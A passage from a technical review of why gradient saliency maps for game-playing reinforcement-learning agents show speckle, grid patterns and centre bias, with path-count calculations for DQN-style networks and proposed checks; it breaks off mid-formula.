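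Shah and colleagues then trained the same kinds of network on images in which the digit was always at the top. The maps highlighted the digit and left the pattern dark. They call the effect feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also marks places where the deciding feature appears in other images. They proved that it can occur even in a very simple setting, where a very wide network has one hidden layer and the signal may appear in any of several blocks. In that setting, the gradient is equally large in every block where the signal could appear and zero in the others.

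Feature leakage fits game-playing agents rather well. In Breakout, the ball can be almost anywhere between the bricks and the paddle, and its position always matters. A network with feature leakage would have sizeable gradients across that whole area in every frame, including the empty parts. Leakage could also explain the bright spots that Rosynski and colleagues saw beside the submarine in Seaquest, where there was no fish. Their pictures can't confirm this, but a version of Shah and colleagues' test would be easy to run on a game. A researcher could train one agent on levels where an object can appear on either side and another on levels where it always appears on the left, then compare the right-hand side of the maps.

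Feature leakage does not explain Kim and colleagues' patch, since nothing useful ever appeared in that corner. The two results are still compatible, because Kim and colleagues showed that a useless area is not completely dark, and Shah and colleagues showed that it can be much darker than the area that matters.

### Recent work on truthful noise

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) revived the idea that the noise is real. They argue mathematically that, for images, fine grain in the gradient map reflects sharp changes in the function the network has learned. Their argument relies on the tendency of neighbouring pixels in an image to have similar values.

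To test the idea, they trained convolutional classifiers that were identical except for the ReLU, which they replaced with smoothed versions. A smoothed ReLU (SoftPlus) computes

(1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)),

so its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 where the ordinary ReLU's slope jumps. A smaller β makes the transition gentler. They measured graininess by the average spatial frequency of the map, which is high when brightness changes sharply over short distances. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, a β of 0.9 cut this from 0.390 to 0.202 on their scale, or nearly in half. Graininess rose with β on all four versions of their data, with ten training runs for each.

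This evidence that sharp transitions at the ReLUs contribute to speckle is much better than what earlier work had. It also applies to networks about as shallow as an Atari agent's, since most of these classifiers had three to five layers. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that depth made little difference, which counts somewhat against shattering as an explanation, although Balduzzi and colleagues measured something else, the similarity of gradients between images in untrained networks. Batch normalisation made the maps considerably grainier. Replacing the ReLU with a smoother function also made the maps very slightly grainier in a vision transformer, a different kind of network, so smoother activations do not always help.

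Mehrpanah and colleagues describe the noise as showing the network's "reliance" on fine detail, but the evidence for this claim is weaker. They stopped training when each network reached a set accuracy, 60% on Imagenette. The smooth networks reached it too, so that level of performance did not require the extra fine detail. With further training, the smoother networks ended up less accurate, which suggests that some of the fine detail was useful. But they note that ReLU networks have better-tested starting weights and train more easily, which could account for part of the gap.

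Training may produce a noisy map even when the task doesn't require one. Shah and colleagues found that feature leakage largely disappeared with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered slightly to fool it. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) offers a theory of why such networks have cleaner maps. It analyses networks with one hidden layer and a training objective related to adversarial training. Among the classifiers that make the fewest possible errors, this objective selects those with a low combination of the average sum of the absolute derivatives and a measure of the network's complexity. That favours gradients concentrated on a few pixels.

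The proof concerns classifiers and does not cover the standard form of adversarial training. But it formalizes a possibility that also matters for agents, which is that two networks can perform equally well on the same task even if one has a speckled map and the other a clean one.

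## Grid patterns caused by strides and pooling

Some of the fine texture in a gradient map comes from the network's architecture and is present before training. Pooling layers and convolution layers with a stride above 1 shrink the image and treat neighbouring pixels differently. The backward pass turns this difference into a regular grid, often called a checkerboard.

### A grid from a blank image

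*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a very small example. It applies a single 2-by-2 filter with stride 2 to a 16-by-16 image in which every pixel is 1. The filter's weights are 1 and 1 in the top row, and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. It then sums the outputs and takes the derivative of the sum with respect to each pixel.

Because the stride equals the filter's width, the filter positions lie side by side like tiles. Each pixel falls in one tile and is multiplied by only one of the four weights, which is its derivative. The gradient is therefore −1 at the lower right pixel of every tile and 1 everywhere else. The image is uniform, so the pattern comes only from the filter and the stride. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights once, and its derivative would be their sum, 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

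This particular grid would not appear in a map of absolute values, because −1 and 1 have the same magnitude. If the fourth weight were 0.1 instead of −1, the grid would still appear.

A different kind of grid appears when the filter's width is not a multiple of its stride. With a width of 3 and a stride of 2, the filter positions overlap unevenly, so pixels along one axis alternate between belonging to one position and two. In two dimensions, a pixel belongs to one, two or four positions. If all the weights were 1, some pixels would have four times the gradient of others. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes this factor of four in networks that generate images. Those networks spread a small grid of numbers over a larger one, which is the same operation as the backward pass through a convolution.

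They also saw the effect of the backward pass when they trained an image generator using gradients from a second network that scored its pictures. The generated pictures had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels when the scoring network's first layer had a stride of 2, but only a very mild one when the stride was 1.

### The path-count rule

Real networks have several layers and many different weights, but a simple rule predicts the typical size of the gradient at each pixel in an untrained network.

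Suppose two filter positions cover a pixel. Its derivative is then w₁g₁ + w₂g₂, where each w is the weight the pixel meets and each g is the derivative at the corresponding output. If the weights are independent of each other and of the g's, with mean zero and variance C, the expected square is

E[(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂)²] = C (E[g₁²] + E[g₂²]).

The cross term 2w₁w₂g₁g₂ averages to zero, so a pixel's expected squared gradient is a constant times the sum of the expected squared gradients at the outputs it feeds into. Having many channels changes only the constant. The same is true of adding a ReLU, if it is equally likely to be active at every position, independently of the weights.

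Applying this step layer by layer gives the path-count rule: a pixel's expected squared gradient is proportional to its path count, the number of routes from that pixel to the last convolution layer. The gradient's typical size is therefore proportional to the square root of the path count. The rule also assumes that the layers after the convolutions start with random weights, so that every cell in the last convolution layer's grid has the same expected squared gradient.

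In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) derived the variance calculation for filters with a stride of 1. They treated the ReLUs as independent of the weights, a simplification they acknowledge. A larger stride changes only which filter positions cover each pixel.

In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) set every weight in an image classifier to 1 so that the backward pass counted routes through the network. They found a checkerboard in ResNets, a family of classifiers that use 3-by-3 filters with stride 2. VGG-19, an older classifier, pools over 2-by-2 squares with stride 2 and had no checkerboard until they widened the squares to 3 by 3.

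### The counts for a published Atari agent

The Atari agents that Greydanus and colleagues trained have the layout that produces uneven path counts. An 80-by-80 frame passes through four convolution layers, each with 3-by-3 filters, a stride of 2 and one pixel of padding, followed by a memory layer and the outputs. Greydanus and colleagues did not publish path counts, so the numbers below are derived from this layout.

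The calculation starts at the last grid, where every cell has a count of 1, and works backward. Cells along one axis are numbered from zero. An even-numbered cell lies under the middle of one filter position and takes that position's count. An odd-numbered cell lies under the edges of two neighbouring positions and takes the sum of their counts.

| Grid | Cells per side | Repeating counts along one axis |
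|---|---|---|
| Output of layer 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Output of layer 3 | 10 | 1, 2 |
| Output of layer 2 | 20 | 1, 3, 2, 3 |
| Output of layer 1 | 40 | 1, 4, 3, 5, 2, 5, 3, 4 |
| Input pixels | 80 | 1, 5, 4, 7, 3, 8, 5, 7, 2, 7, 5, 8, 3, 7, 4, 5 |

The counts repeat every 16 pixels, except near the right and bottom edges, where they are lower. A pixel's count is its row's count times its column's count, so it ranges from 1 × 1 = 1 to 8 × 8 = 64. The typical size of the gradient before training therefore varies by a factor of √64 = 8, by the path-count rule.

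Even neighbouring pixels can differ greatly. The pixel in the top left corner of each 16-by-16 block has a count of 1, while the next pixel along the diagonal has a count of 25 and a typical gradient five times as large. The average count is twice as high in odd-numbered rows and columns as in even-numbered ones, so the finest pattern repeats every two pixels. Coarser patterns repeat every four, eight and 16 pixels.

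In a single map, this grid would appear as speckle that is systematically stronger at some positions, not as a clean chessboard. The rule gives only the typical size of the derivative at each pixel. The actual derivatives scatter widely around zero, so a pixel with a large typical derivative can still be dark by chance. A moving object could also flicker, because its brightness would partly depend on which pixels it covered.

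Greydanus and colleagues based their poor opinion of gradient maps on agents with this layout, so some of what they disliked may have come from the 3-by-3 filters rather than from gradient maps in general. Their coarser perturbation maps would largely hide the fine grid. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the speckle in their gradient maps follows the predicted pattern.

Uneven sensitivity could also affect maps that researchers reduce to black and white. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) computes gradient maps for agents that play Starpilot, a game with small, fast projectiles. It clips each map at its 99th percentile, rescales it to 0–1, and marks every pixel above 0.1. It then compares the share of the frame left unmarked for different networks, and treats a larger share as a sign that the gradient is concentrated in a smaller region. If the most sensitive pixels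 in a region scored 0.4, an eightfold variation like the one above would put the least sensitive at 0.05, below the threshold. The mask would then have holes, and the network would appear more selective than it is. Whether this happened depends on the strides and pooling of the networks compared.

### Why DQN is different

In the DQN's first two layers, the filter widths (8 and 4) are multiples of the strides (4 and 2), so the filter positions overlap evenly. Along one axis, a pixel in the middle of the frame feeds two filter positions in the first layer, each of those outputs feeds two in the second, and each of those feeds three in the third. Every pixel in that area therefore has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 routes through the three layers per axis, or 144 in two dimensions. The counts fall gradually towards the borders and do not form a grid.

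The DQN can still have a grid like the one in Herdt and colleagues' example. Its first-layer filters move four pixels at a time, so the pixels in each 4-by-4 block are multiplied by different weights. Each filter has 64 weights for a given frame and applies four of them to a pixel. It applies four others to the pixel one step to the right, and the same four as for the first pixel to the one four steps to the right.

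Before training, this effect should be small. With 32 filters, each position in the block depends on 32 × 4 = 128 first-layer weights per frame, so random differences between positions mostly average out. If the weights are normally distributed, the typical gradient size varies between positions with a standard deviation of about 6%. This figure is also derived, under the same assumptions as the path-count rule, and is much smaller than the factor of 8.

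### What training may change

Trained weights are neither random nor independent, so training could weaken or strengthen either grid. For the DQN's layout, it could well strengthen it. For example, a learned filter may put most of its weight near its centre, which would favour the pixels that meet those weights. Odena and colleagues report that image generators whose filters overlap evenly still often learn filters that produce checkerboards, though milder ones. One of their examples uses filters of width 4 and stride 2, the same as the DQN's second layer.

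There is better evidence that an uneven layout affects the gradients of trained networks. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) took ResNet classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs and averaged their gradients over many images, after discarding negative values. Averaging largely cancels the speckle of individual images but keeps any pattern tied to fixed pixel positions, and the averaged gradients showed a checkerboard.

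They then widened the odd-sized filters by adding a row and a column of zeros, which leaves the network's output unchanged at first, and trained the networks further on a smaller set of photographs. The checkerboard disappeared, but accuracy fell slightly, by about one percentage point in the three large networks with the clearest figures, so the uneven layout was not hurting ordinary classification.

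Networks with the usual filters learned more slowly than those with widened filters on a task that looks more like a video game. Kim, Choi and colleagues placed an 8-by-8 square at a random position in each photograph and trained new networks to tell whether the square was black or red. A ResNet-101 with the usual filters took 28 passes through the data on average to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 10 for one with the widened filters. An agent that has to find a small ball anywhere on the screen may face a similar difficulty, though the ball is usually white on black and the agent mostly needs to know its position, not its colour.

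These results suggest that the grid is a real property of the network. The output responds more strongly to a change at a favoured pixel, and the map shows this correctly. But the cause has nothing to do with the game, so a bright pixel beside a dark one is not evidence that the agent has found something more important there.

The same averaging would be easy to do for an agent. A researcher could collect the absolute gradients over thousands of frames, group the pixels by their position within a 16-by-16 block, and compare the 256 averages with the path counts. Doing this before and after training would show how much of the predicted eightfold variation remains after training.

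### Max-pooling and excess high frequencies

Max-pooling shrinks a grid by keeping only the largest value in each small window. On the backward pass, the cell with that value receives the whole derivative and the others receive zero. If the derivative at the output is 4, one cell in a 2-by-2 window receives 4 and the other three receive 0. Average-pooling would give each cell 1. The position of the largest value depends on the image, so max-pooling produces a less regular pattern than a stride does, but an equally fine-grained one.

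Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured this fine grain with a Fourier transform, which splits a map into smooth variation (low frequencies) and rapid variation between nearby pixels (high frequencies). They averaged the results over 1,000 images for each of several saliency methods and found that gradient-based maps had more high-frequency power than perturbation maps.

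To find the source, they measured the gradient at every layer as it passed backwards through a ResNet50. The share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy of the network had much the same profile, so training was not the cause. When they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, the high frequencies fell considerably. VGG16, an older classifier, gave similar results. In that network, a pooling stride of 1 added less high-frequency content than a stride of 2, while going from 2 to 4 made little difference.

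The comparison with average-pooling is strong evidence about these classifiers. It applies less directly to the agents above, since neither the DQN nor Greydanus and colleagues' network has pooling layers. Their strided convolutions could still cause grid patterns. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that activate chosen units, reports that strided convolutions and pooling each create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

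### Filtering the grid out

If the high frequencies are an artefact, removing them should improve the maps. Muzellec and colleagues applied a filter that keeps only frequencies below a cut-off, and scored the maps with two tests. The deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how fast the classifier's confidence falls. The insertion test adds those pixels first to a blank image and measures how fast the confidence rises. Their faithfulness score is the insertion score minus the deletion score. For each network and saliency method, they chose the cut-off that maximised this score on one set of 1,280 images and reported results on another.

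| Network | Plain gradient | Filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| ConvNeXt | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Vision transformer | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The best perturbation method scored 0.41 on ResNet50, so filtering closed a little under half of the gap. The gain was small for the vision transformer, which has no max-pooling. A third measure, of how well the scores of random groups of pixels match the drop in confidence when those pixels are removed, barely changed on ResNet50 (0.40 before filtering and 0.39 after).

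The improvement also seems to come from the insertion test. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced missing pixels with random noise, filtering raised the ResNet50 insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 but slightly worsened the deletion score, from 0.08 to 0.09 (lower is better). Filtered maps may therefore be better at marking regions that are enough for a correct answer, but not at finding the individual pixels whose removal does the most damage.

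Filtering is riskier for games. In one of Muzellec and colleagues' examples, the best cut-off was 10 cycles per image. On an 84-pixel frame, that cut-off would remove any variation that repeats more often than about every 8 pixels, smearing Breakout's ball over a much larger area. A cut-off tuned on game frames would probably be higher, but would let more of the grid through.

Herdt and colleagues tried to remove the checkerboard at its source. Their simplest method changes only the backward pass. At each strided convolution after the first, it makes four copies of the gradient, shifts them by zero or one pixel along each axis, and averages them. This cut the total variation of gradient maps, a measure of the differences between neighbouring pixels, by 19.5% on average across four classifiers.

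These maps were computed at hidden layers, where the checkerboard was strong. The ResNet34 maps shown at the input were smooth even without the fix, so a grid inside a network is not always visible at the pixels.

The smoother maps also did worse on the deletion test. With DeepLift, a relative of the gradient method, the shifted average raised the deletion score by 16.2% on the ImageNet classifiers and barely changed the insertion score. Discussing a related fix with the same drawback, Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network's strides make it depend more on some pixels than on others. If so, removing the grid makes a map easier to read but less accurate about which pixels the output depends on.

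## Why gradients can be larger in the middle of the frame

Gradient maps may be brighter in the middle because the network's layout gives central pixels more influence on the output, even before training. They may also be brighter there because the objects that matter are usually near the centre, in which case a bright centre is correct.

### One unit and its receptive field

A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its value. Luo and colleagues showed that a unit is usually most sensitive to the pixels at the centre of this field, because more paths through the network connect those pixels to the unit.

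Suppose a network reads a single row of pixels through filters of width 2 and stride 1. Each unit in the first layer depends on two pixels, with one route from each. A unit in the second layer depends on three pixels, with 1, 2 and 1 routes, and a unit in the fourth depends on five, with 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. With more layers, these counts approach a Gaussian curve. The same happens with wider filters, because a route takes one sideways step per layer and the sum of many independent steps is roughly Gaussian. By the path-count rule, the expected squared gradient in a network with random weights also has this shape.

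The bell curve widens slowly as the network gets deeper. With n layers of filters of width k, its standard deviation is

√(n(k² − 1)/12),

while the receptive field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide. Twenty layers of width-3 filters give a field of 41 pixels and a standard deviation of about 3.7, so about 95% of the routes start in the central 15 pixels. Luo and colleagues call the region with a non-negligible influence the effective receptive field.

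Luo and colleagues measured the effective receptive field by setting the derivative to 1 at the central unit of the last layer and 0 at all the others, then running the backward pass. Averaged over several sets of random weights, the gradients were close to Gaussian, though slightly less so in networks with ReLUs. They then trained a network to label the parts of street scenes. Its effective receptive field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 afterwards, out of a possible 505. The effective receptive field of a CIFAR-10 classifier also grew with training, but these are only two networks.

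Kim, Choi and colleagues found roughly Gaussian fields in nine trained ImageNet classifiers, with standard deviations of 57 to 97 pixels on images 224 pixels wide. The fields did not keep widening with depth, as ResNet-152's was slightly narrower than ResNet-50's.

### From one unit to the whole map

These results don't imply that every gradient map has a bright spot in the middle, because an agent's output depends on all the cells of the last convolution grid, each with its own receptive field. The fields' overlapping bell curves add up to a plateau that falls off towards the border, where fewer fields overlap.

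The DQN is a good example because its convolutions use no padding, as the code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. Each cell of its 7-by-7 grid has a receptive field 36 pixels wide, and neighbouring fields start 8 pixels apart. Along one axis, the path counts for a single cell are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in successive blocks of 4 pixels. The table adds up the counts for the first 36 pixels from the left edge. It omits the last two of the seven cells because their fields start further right.

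| Pixels | 0–3 | 4–7 | 8–11 | 12–15 | 16–19 | 20–23 | 24–27 | 28–31 | 32–35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cell 2 | | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Cell 3 | | | | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Cell 4 | | | | | | | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cell 5 | | | | | | | | | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 |

The total stays at 12 from pixel 28 to pixel 55 and then falls symmetrically to 1 at the right edge. In two dimensions, there are 144 routes at the centre, 12 at the midpoint of an edge and 1 in a corner.

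Under the path-count rule, the typical gradient scales with the square root of these counts, so before training it is 12 times as large at the centre as in a corner, and about 3.5 times as large as at the midpoint of an edge. Like the other path counts here, these figures come from the layout and assume random weights, and nobody appears to have checked them on an agent.

Because of the square root, the typical gradient falls off more gently than the counts do. Along a straight line from the centre to one side, it is still 71% of its central value at 12 pixels from the edge, and 58% at 8 pixels. An untrained DQN's average map should therefore have a broad bright centre, a dim rim and very dark corners. Some important objects are in that rim, such as Pong's paddles, which are roughly 10 pixels from the sides of the frame.

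### How padding changes the fall-off

Greydanus and colleagues' network pads the input to every convolution by one pixel, which removes most of the fall-off. Along each axis, the five cells of its last grid have receptive fields centred on pixels 0, 16, 32, 48 and 64. The first field is centred on the edge of the frame, so pixels at the left and top have as many routes as those in the middle, about 5.1 per axis on average.

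The right and bottom edges have slightly fewer routes than the left and top edges because no cell is centred on pixel 80. The last 16 pixels average only 2.6 routes, and their typical gradient is about 1.4 times smaller. Without padding, the average would drop to about 2.5 routes on all four sides.

Alsallakh and colleagues describe the same lopsidedness in image classifiers and give a formula for the image sizes that avoid it. For a network with four layers like these, the width must be one more than a multiple of 16. Greydanus and colleagues used frames of 80 by 80 pixels. With frames of 81 by 81, the network would have treated all four sides alike.

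We suggested earlier measuring centre bias as the share of a map's brightness that falls in the central quarter of the frame. The path counts give the expected share for untrained networks, if the gradients at different pixels differ only in their typical size.

| Network before training | Typical gradient at the centre compared with a corner | Share of brightness in the central quarter |
|---|---|---|
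| Perfectly even map | the same | 25% |
| Greydanus and colleagues' network | the same at top left, about 2 times at bottom right | 29% |
| 2013 DQN, two convolution layers | 4 times | 30% |
| Later DQN, three convolution layers | 12 times | 40% |

So two agents could play the same game equally well but have saliency maps that differ in central brightness because one network uses padding. A comparison of the maps would have to allow for this.

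Alsallakh and colleagues mapped the path counts for the classifier VGG-19. Without padding, large areas of the image had far fewer paths than the middle. With a border of zeros, the usual choice, only the edges had fewer. Mirror padding, which fills the border with a reflection of the image, made the counts equal everywhere. The edge region with fewer paths was about twice as wide in ResNet-101 as in ResNet-50, which has half as many of the relevant layers. It also took up a larger share of small images, which matters for agents because their frames are usually small.

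### Blind spots near the border

A pixel with a low path count has less influence before training, but training can change this because the DQN's fully connected layer can learn larger weights for the outer grid cells. Zahavy and colleagues' maps of a trained DQN highlighted the score digits at the top of the Breakout screen, so training can evidently make gradients near the border large.

Some networks average the last grid into one number per channel, so their later layers cannot give different weights to different positions. The agents in *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein et al., 2025) do this, as do many image classifiers. *Top-GAP* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) compared how strongly a central cell and a corner cell of the last grid responded to the whole image. The two cells differed little in most of the eight combinations of standard classifier and dataset tested, although the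 photographs usually had their subject in the middle. This suggests that central subjects alone need not make a classifier's central cells much more sensitive. However, the comparison was between grid cells, so it is only weak evidence about the brightness of individual pixels in a saliency map.

Padding can also create blind spots away from the edge of the frame. Alsallakh and colleagues investigated a traffic-light detector that found a clearly visible light in one video frame and missed it in the next. Zero padding around the border had created bands of unusual activity, which grew thicker and moved inwards from layer to layer. A light inside one of these bands got a detection score of only 7%, but shifting the picture up or down raised the score well above the detection threshold. Retraining with mirror padding raised the detector's average precision from 50% to 57%. A dark band in a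 gradient map could therefore be the result of padding even if it doesn't touch the edge.

A network can also use zero padding to locate the border of the image. *Padding Aware Neurons* (Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres, 2023) reports that most, if not all, convolutional models trained with a fixed kind of padding contain filters that detect the border. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) compares networks with and without zero padding and finds that padding affects accuracy most near the border. Border-detecting filters could make a gradient map brighter there, which would partly hide a centre bias. The evidence on padding so far comes from image models.

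The positions of objects during training can matter even more. In *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, Szabó and Horváth (2021) trained U-Nets, which label every pixel of an image, to find handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. When all the training digits were near the centre, the error on digits near the edge was more than 16,000 times the error on central ones. Training near the edge and testing at the centre only about doubled the error. The digits were always completely inside the frame, so missing parts did not cause the failures.

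Szabó and Horváth also compared the gradient map for a central digit with the maps for shifted copies. In networks trained on central digits, the map changed sharply when the digit came close to the border, but this didn't happen in networks trained on digits near the edge. Szabó and Horváth suspect that the networks trained on central digits never learned to handle zero padding. An agent whose important objects were always mid-screen during training might likewise have unreliable gradients near the edge, which could be too large or too small.

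### When a bright centre is correct

Many games keep the agent, or whatever it is facing, in the middle of the frame. Trumpp and colleagues list where the agent can appear in the 16 Procgen games, which have randomly generated levels. *Griddly* (2020), a platform for building grid-based games, uses a view that follows the agent but places it at the bottom. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016) trains agents in Labyrinth, a set of first-person 3D mazes. The table also includes two Atari games with a fixed screen.

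| Environment | Position of the agent in the frame | Would important content make the centre bright? |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Caveflyer, Jumper, Ninja (Procgen) | Always in the middle | Probably |
| Climber, Fruitbot, Plunder (Procgen) | Fixed height, moves sideways | Perhaps |
| The other nine Procgen games | Moves in both directions | Depends on the game |
| Breakout, Pong (Atari) | Paddle near an edge | When the ball is there |
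| Griddly, partial view | Middle of the bottom row | Less likely, as the agent looks ahead from the bottom |
| Labyrinth | Behind the camera | Often, as the agent faces the middle |

Mnih and colleagues' cropping of Atari frames can also bring the action closer to the middle by removing margins where nothing happens. But in Breakout the bricks and the paddle are still at opposite ends of the frame, so a map that was bright only in the middle would miss much of what matters.

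In first-person games, the agent can bring an important object to the centre of the frame, as when it turns to aim at an enemy. But the maps in these games are not always brightest in the centre. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) shows selected examples of plain gradient maps for agents in a first-person shooter. In a shooting task, the maps of both the state value and the policy were bright around the monster. In a task where the agent had to collect medical kits, the map for one frame was brightest in the lower left corner, where there were kits and no wall.

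In a game like CoinRun, a bright centre is more likely to come from the obstacles just around the agent's figure than from the figure itself, because the obstacles' positions change and determine what the agent should do next. The figure is always in the same place, so its position gives the network no information, though its pose may show whether it is jumping.

In an experiment that fits this reasoning, Beylier and colleagues trained a simulated arm to press one of four coloured buttons, using camera images and signals about the arm's joints and forces. When the buttons stayed in the same places, the agents relied heavily on the joint and force signals. When the buttons moved by 10 cm at random during training, they were significantly more prominent in the agents' saliency maps, and plain gradients showed the same increase. The buttons mattered equally to the task in both versions, but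 an agent could find fixed buttons without looking at them. An important object in the middle of the frame can therefore be fairly dark in a saliency map if its position never changes.

There is also some evidence that having separate weights for each position affects what agents learn. Trumpp and colleagues compared a standard network, which has such weights, with their version, which averages over positions. The standard network did better only in CoinRun and Ninja, which both keep the agent in the middle of the frame, and mainly early in training. Its lead faded on harder levels, and it had no advantage in Caveflyer, which also centres the agent. Position-specific weights may help an agent learn quickly that the area around the centre matters. If so, a bright centre in the saliency map would reflect something the agent had learned about the game, even though the network's layout made it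 easier to learn.

### Telling the causes apart

A single bright map can't show whether the layout or the content is responsible. Four checks could help.

| Check | If the layout is responsible | If the content is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Average many maps | The average follows the path counts | The average follows the usual positions of important objects |
| Use random weights | The centre stays bright | The extra brightness disappears |
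| Shift the whole frame | The bright area stays where it was | The bright area moves with the picture |
| Move one object | The bright area stays where it was | The bright area follows the object |

To test for centre bias, a researcher would average the absolute gradients at each pixel over thousands of frames from many different games. This removes most of the speckle, as in Kim, Choi and colleagues' test of classifiers. Averaging alone can't establish centre bias, because a ball that often crosses the middle would also leave a bright patch there. Beylier and colleagues averaged agents' maps over a fixed set of frames, but they added up the scores for each object, such as the ball or the paddle, so their totals can't show whether the same object scores higher in the middle than near the edge.

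The same frames then go through several copies of the network with random weights. For the DQN, the path counts predict that about 40% of the brightness will fall in the central quarter. If the trained agent's share is 60%, training has increased it. A share of 40% in the trained agent is harder to interpret, because training might have evened out the layout's effect while important content made the centre brighter again. Comparing the two average maps pixel by pixel would be more informative than comparing only the shares.

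Greydanus and colleagues showed maps of untrained Atari agents next to maps of trained ones and found the untrained agents' maps unfocused. But they used perturbation maps and didn't measure central brightness. Beylier and colleagues followed agents' maps throughout training, but they analysed the maps by object and didn't measure central brightness either.

Moving the whole frame 20 pixels to the left should also move any brightness in the saliency map that comes from the frame's content. But the shift leaves a gap on the right, and filling it with black creates a new edge that may have large gradients. The agent may also behave strangely because it has never seen the game shifted this way.

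Trumpp and colleagues avoided the first problem in the Procgen game Bigfish by moving only the agent and the other characters against a still background. The standard network's action probabilities changed substantially, while those of the version with averaging were much more stable. This shows that an agent can depend strongly on absolute position, so a map might change after a shift because the agent has learned to expect things in certain places. Trumpp and colleagues did not compute saliency maps for the shifted frames, though Szabó and Horváth did compute maps for shifted inputs to U-Nets.

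**Moving one object** changes the frame much less, especially if the object ends up somewhere it could appear in normal play. Researchers have done this with agents. *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, for example, moved bricks in Breakout. But they haven't used it to measure centre bias, which would mean placing the same object at many distances from the centre and plotting its brightness in the saliency map against distance. The ball in Breakout would suit this test well. Its importance also depends on its height and direction, so the fairest comparison would be between balls at the same height moving in the same direction.

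All these checks use an already trained agent. It would be more decisive to train a new agent with the game in a different part of the frame. Xing and colleagues' driving agent would be a good candidate because its maps were bright only in the central region. A researcher could place its 128-by-128 camera image in the top left corner of a 192-by-192 black frame and train the agent again. The middle of the camera image would then be 32 pixels above and 32 pixels to the left of the middle of the frame. If the bright area appeared in the middle of the camera image, the likely cause would be the content, and if it appeared in the middle of the larger frame, the likely cause would be the layout.

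## Which output is differentiated: state value, advantage or policy

A gradient map depends on the network, the frame and which output the researcher differentiates. For a DQN, researchers usually choose the highest action value. This value reflects both how well the game is going and how good the action is, so the map mixes the two.

### How the state value can hide the choice

An action value is the state value plus the advantage, Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a), so its derivative with respect to a pixel is

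∂Q(s,a)/∂xᵢ = ∂V(s)/∂xᵢ + ∂A(s,a)/∂xᵢ.

The first term is the same for every action. Suppose an agent can only move left or right, and take V to be the plain average of the two action values. The derivatives at two pixels might be:

| Pixel | V | A, left | A, right | Q, left | Q, right | Difference between the Qs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the score display | 5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
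| At the edge of the ball | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The maps for left and right look alike at the score pixel, but only the 0.2 difference between them affects the choice of action. In the map for moving left, the score pixel is more than three times as bright as the ball pixel, even though the ball pixel has ten times as much effect on that choice.

The numbers are invented, but real agents may have a similar imbalance. Wang and colleagues report that in a trained agent for Seaquest, the best action beat the second best by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. A 1% change in that state value would be 0.15, nearly four times the gap between the actions, but it wouldn't change their order. These figures measure outputs rather than gradients, so they make the imbalance plausible but don't prove it.

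In a Ms. Pac-Man example from *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) differentiated the value of the chosen action, which was to go right. The map marked a vague region and did not make clear why the agent went right. They attributed this to the use of pixels and masked whole objects instead. But they still measured the change in the chosen action's value, so an object that made every action equally better would score highly.

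*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which the state value changed but the agent's behaviour did not. The agent played CoinRun, where the state value is roughly the estimated chance of reaching the coin. In one frame, the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98%. A map of the state value should mark that shape, even though the error was too brief to affect what the agent did. Hilton and colleagues interpret positive contributions to the state value as good news and negative ones as bad news, which is more careful than interpreting them as reasons for the action.

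A researcher can separate the state-value and advantage parts of the action values without a special network. The backward pass described earlier starts with 1 at the chosen output and 0 at the others. For Breakout's four actions, starting instead with 0.75 at the chosen output and −0.25 at each of the others gives the gradient of that action's lead over the average action. Starting with 0.25 at every output gives the gradient of the average. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) scored saliency maps separately for state value and advantage because the action values mix the two.

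### Adding the same term to every score

The problem is more general than the state value. Adding any function c(s) of the image to the score of every action leaves the agent's choice unchanged, because the same action still has the highest score, but it adds the gradient of c to the gradient of each score. If c is 1,000 times the brightness of the top left pixel, that pixel will dominate every map. A suitable c could also make the map for one action blank at a given frame by cancelling its gradient there.

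Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make this argument for image classifiers. A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function,

πₐ = exp(zₐ) / Σ_b exp(z_b),

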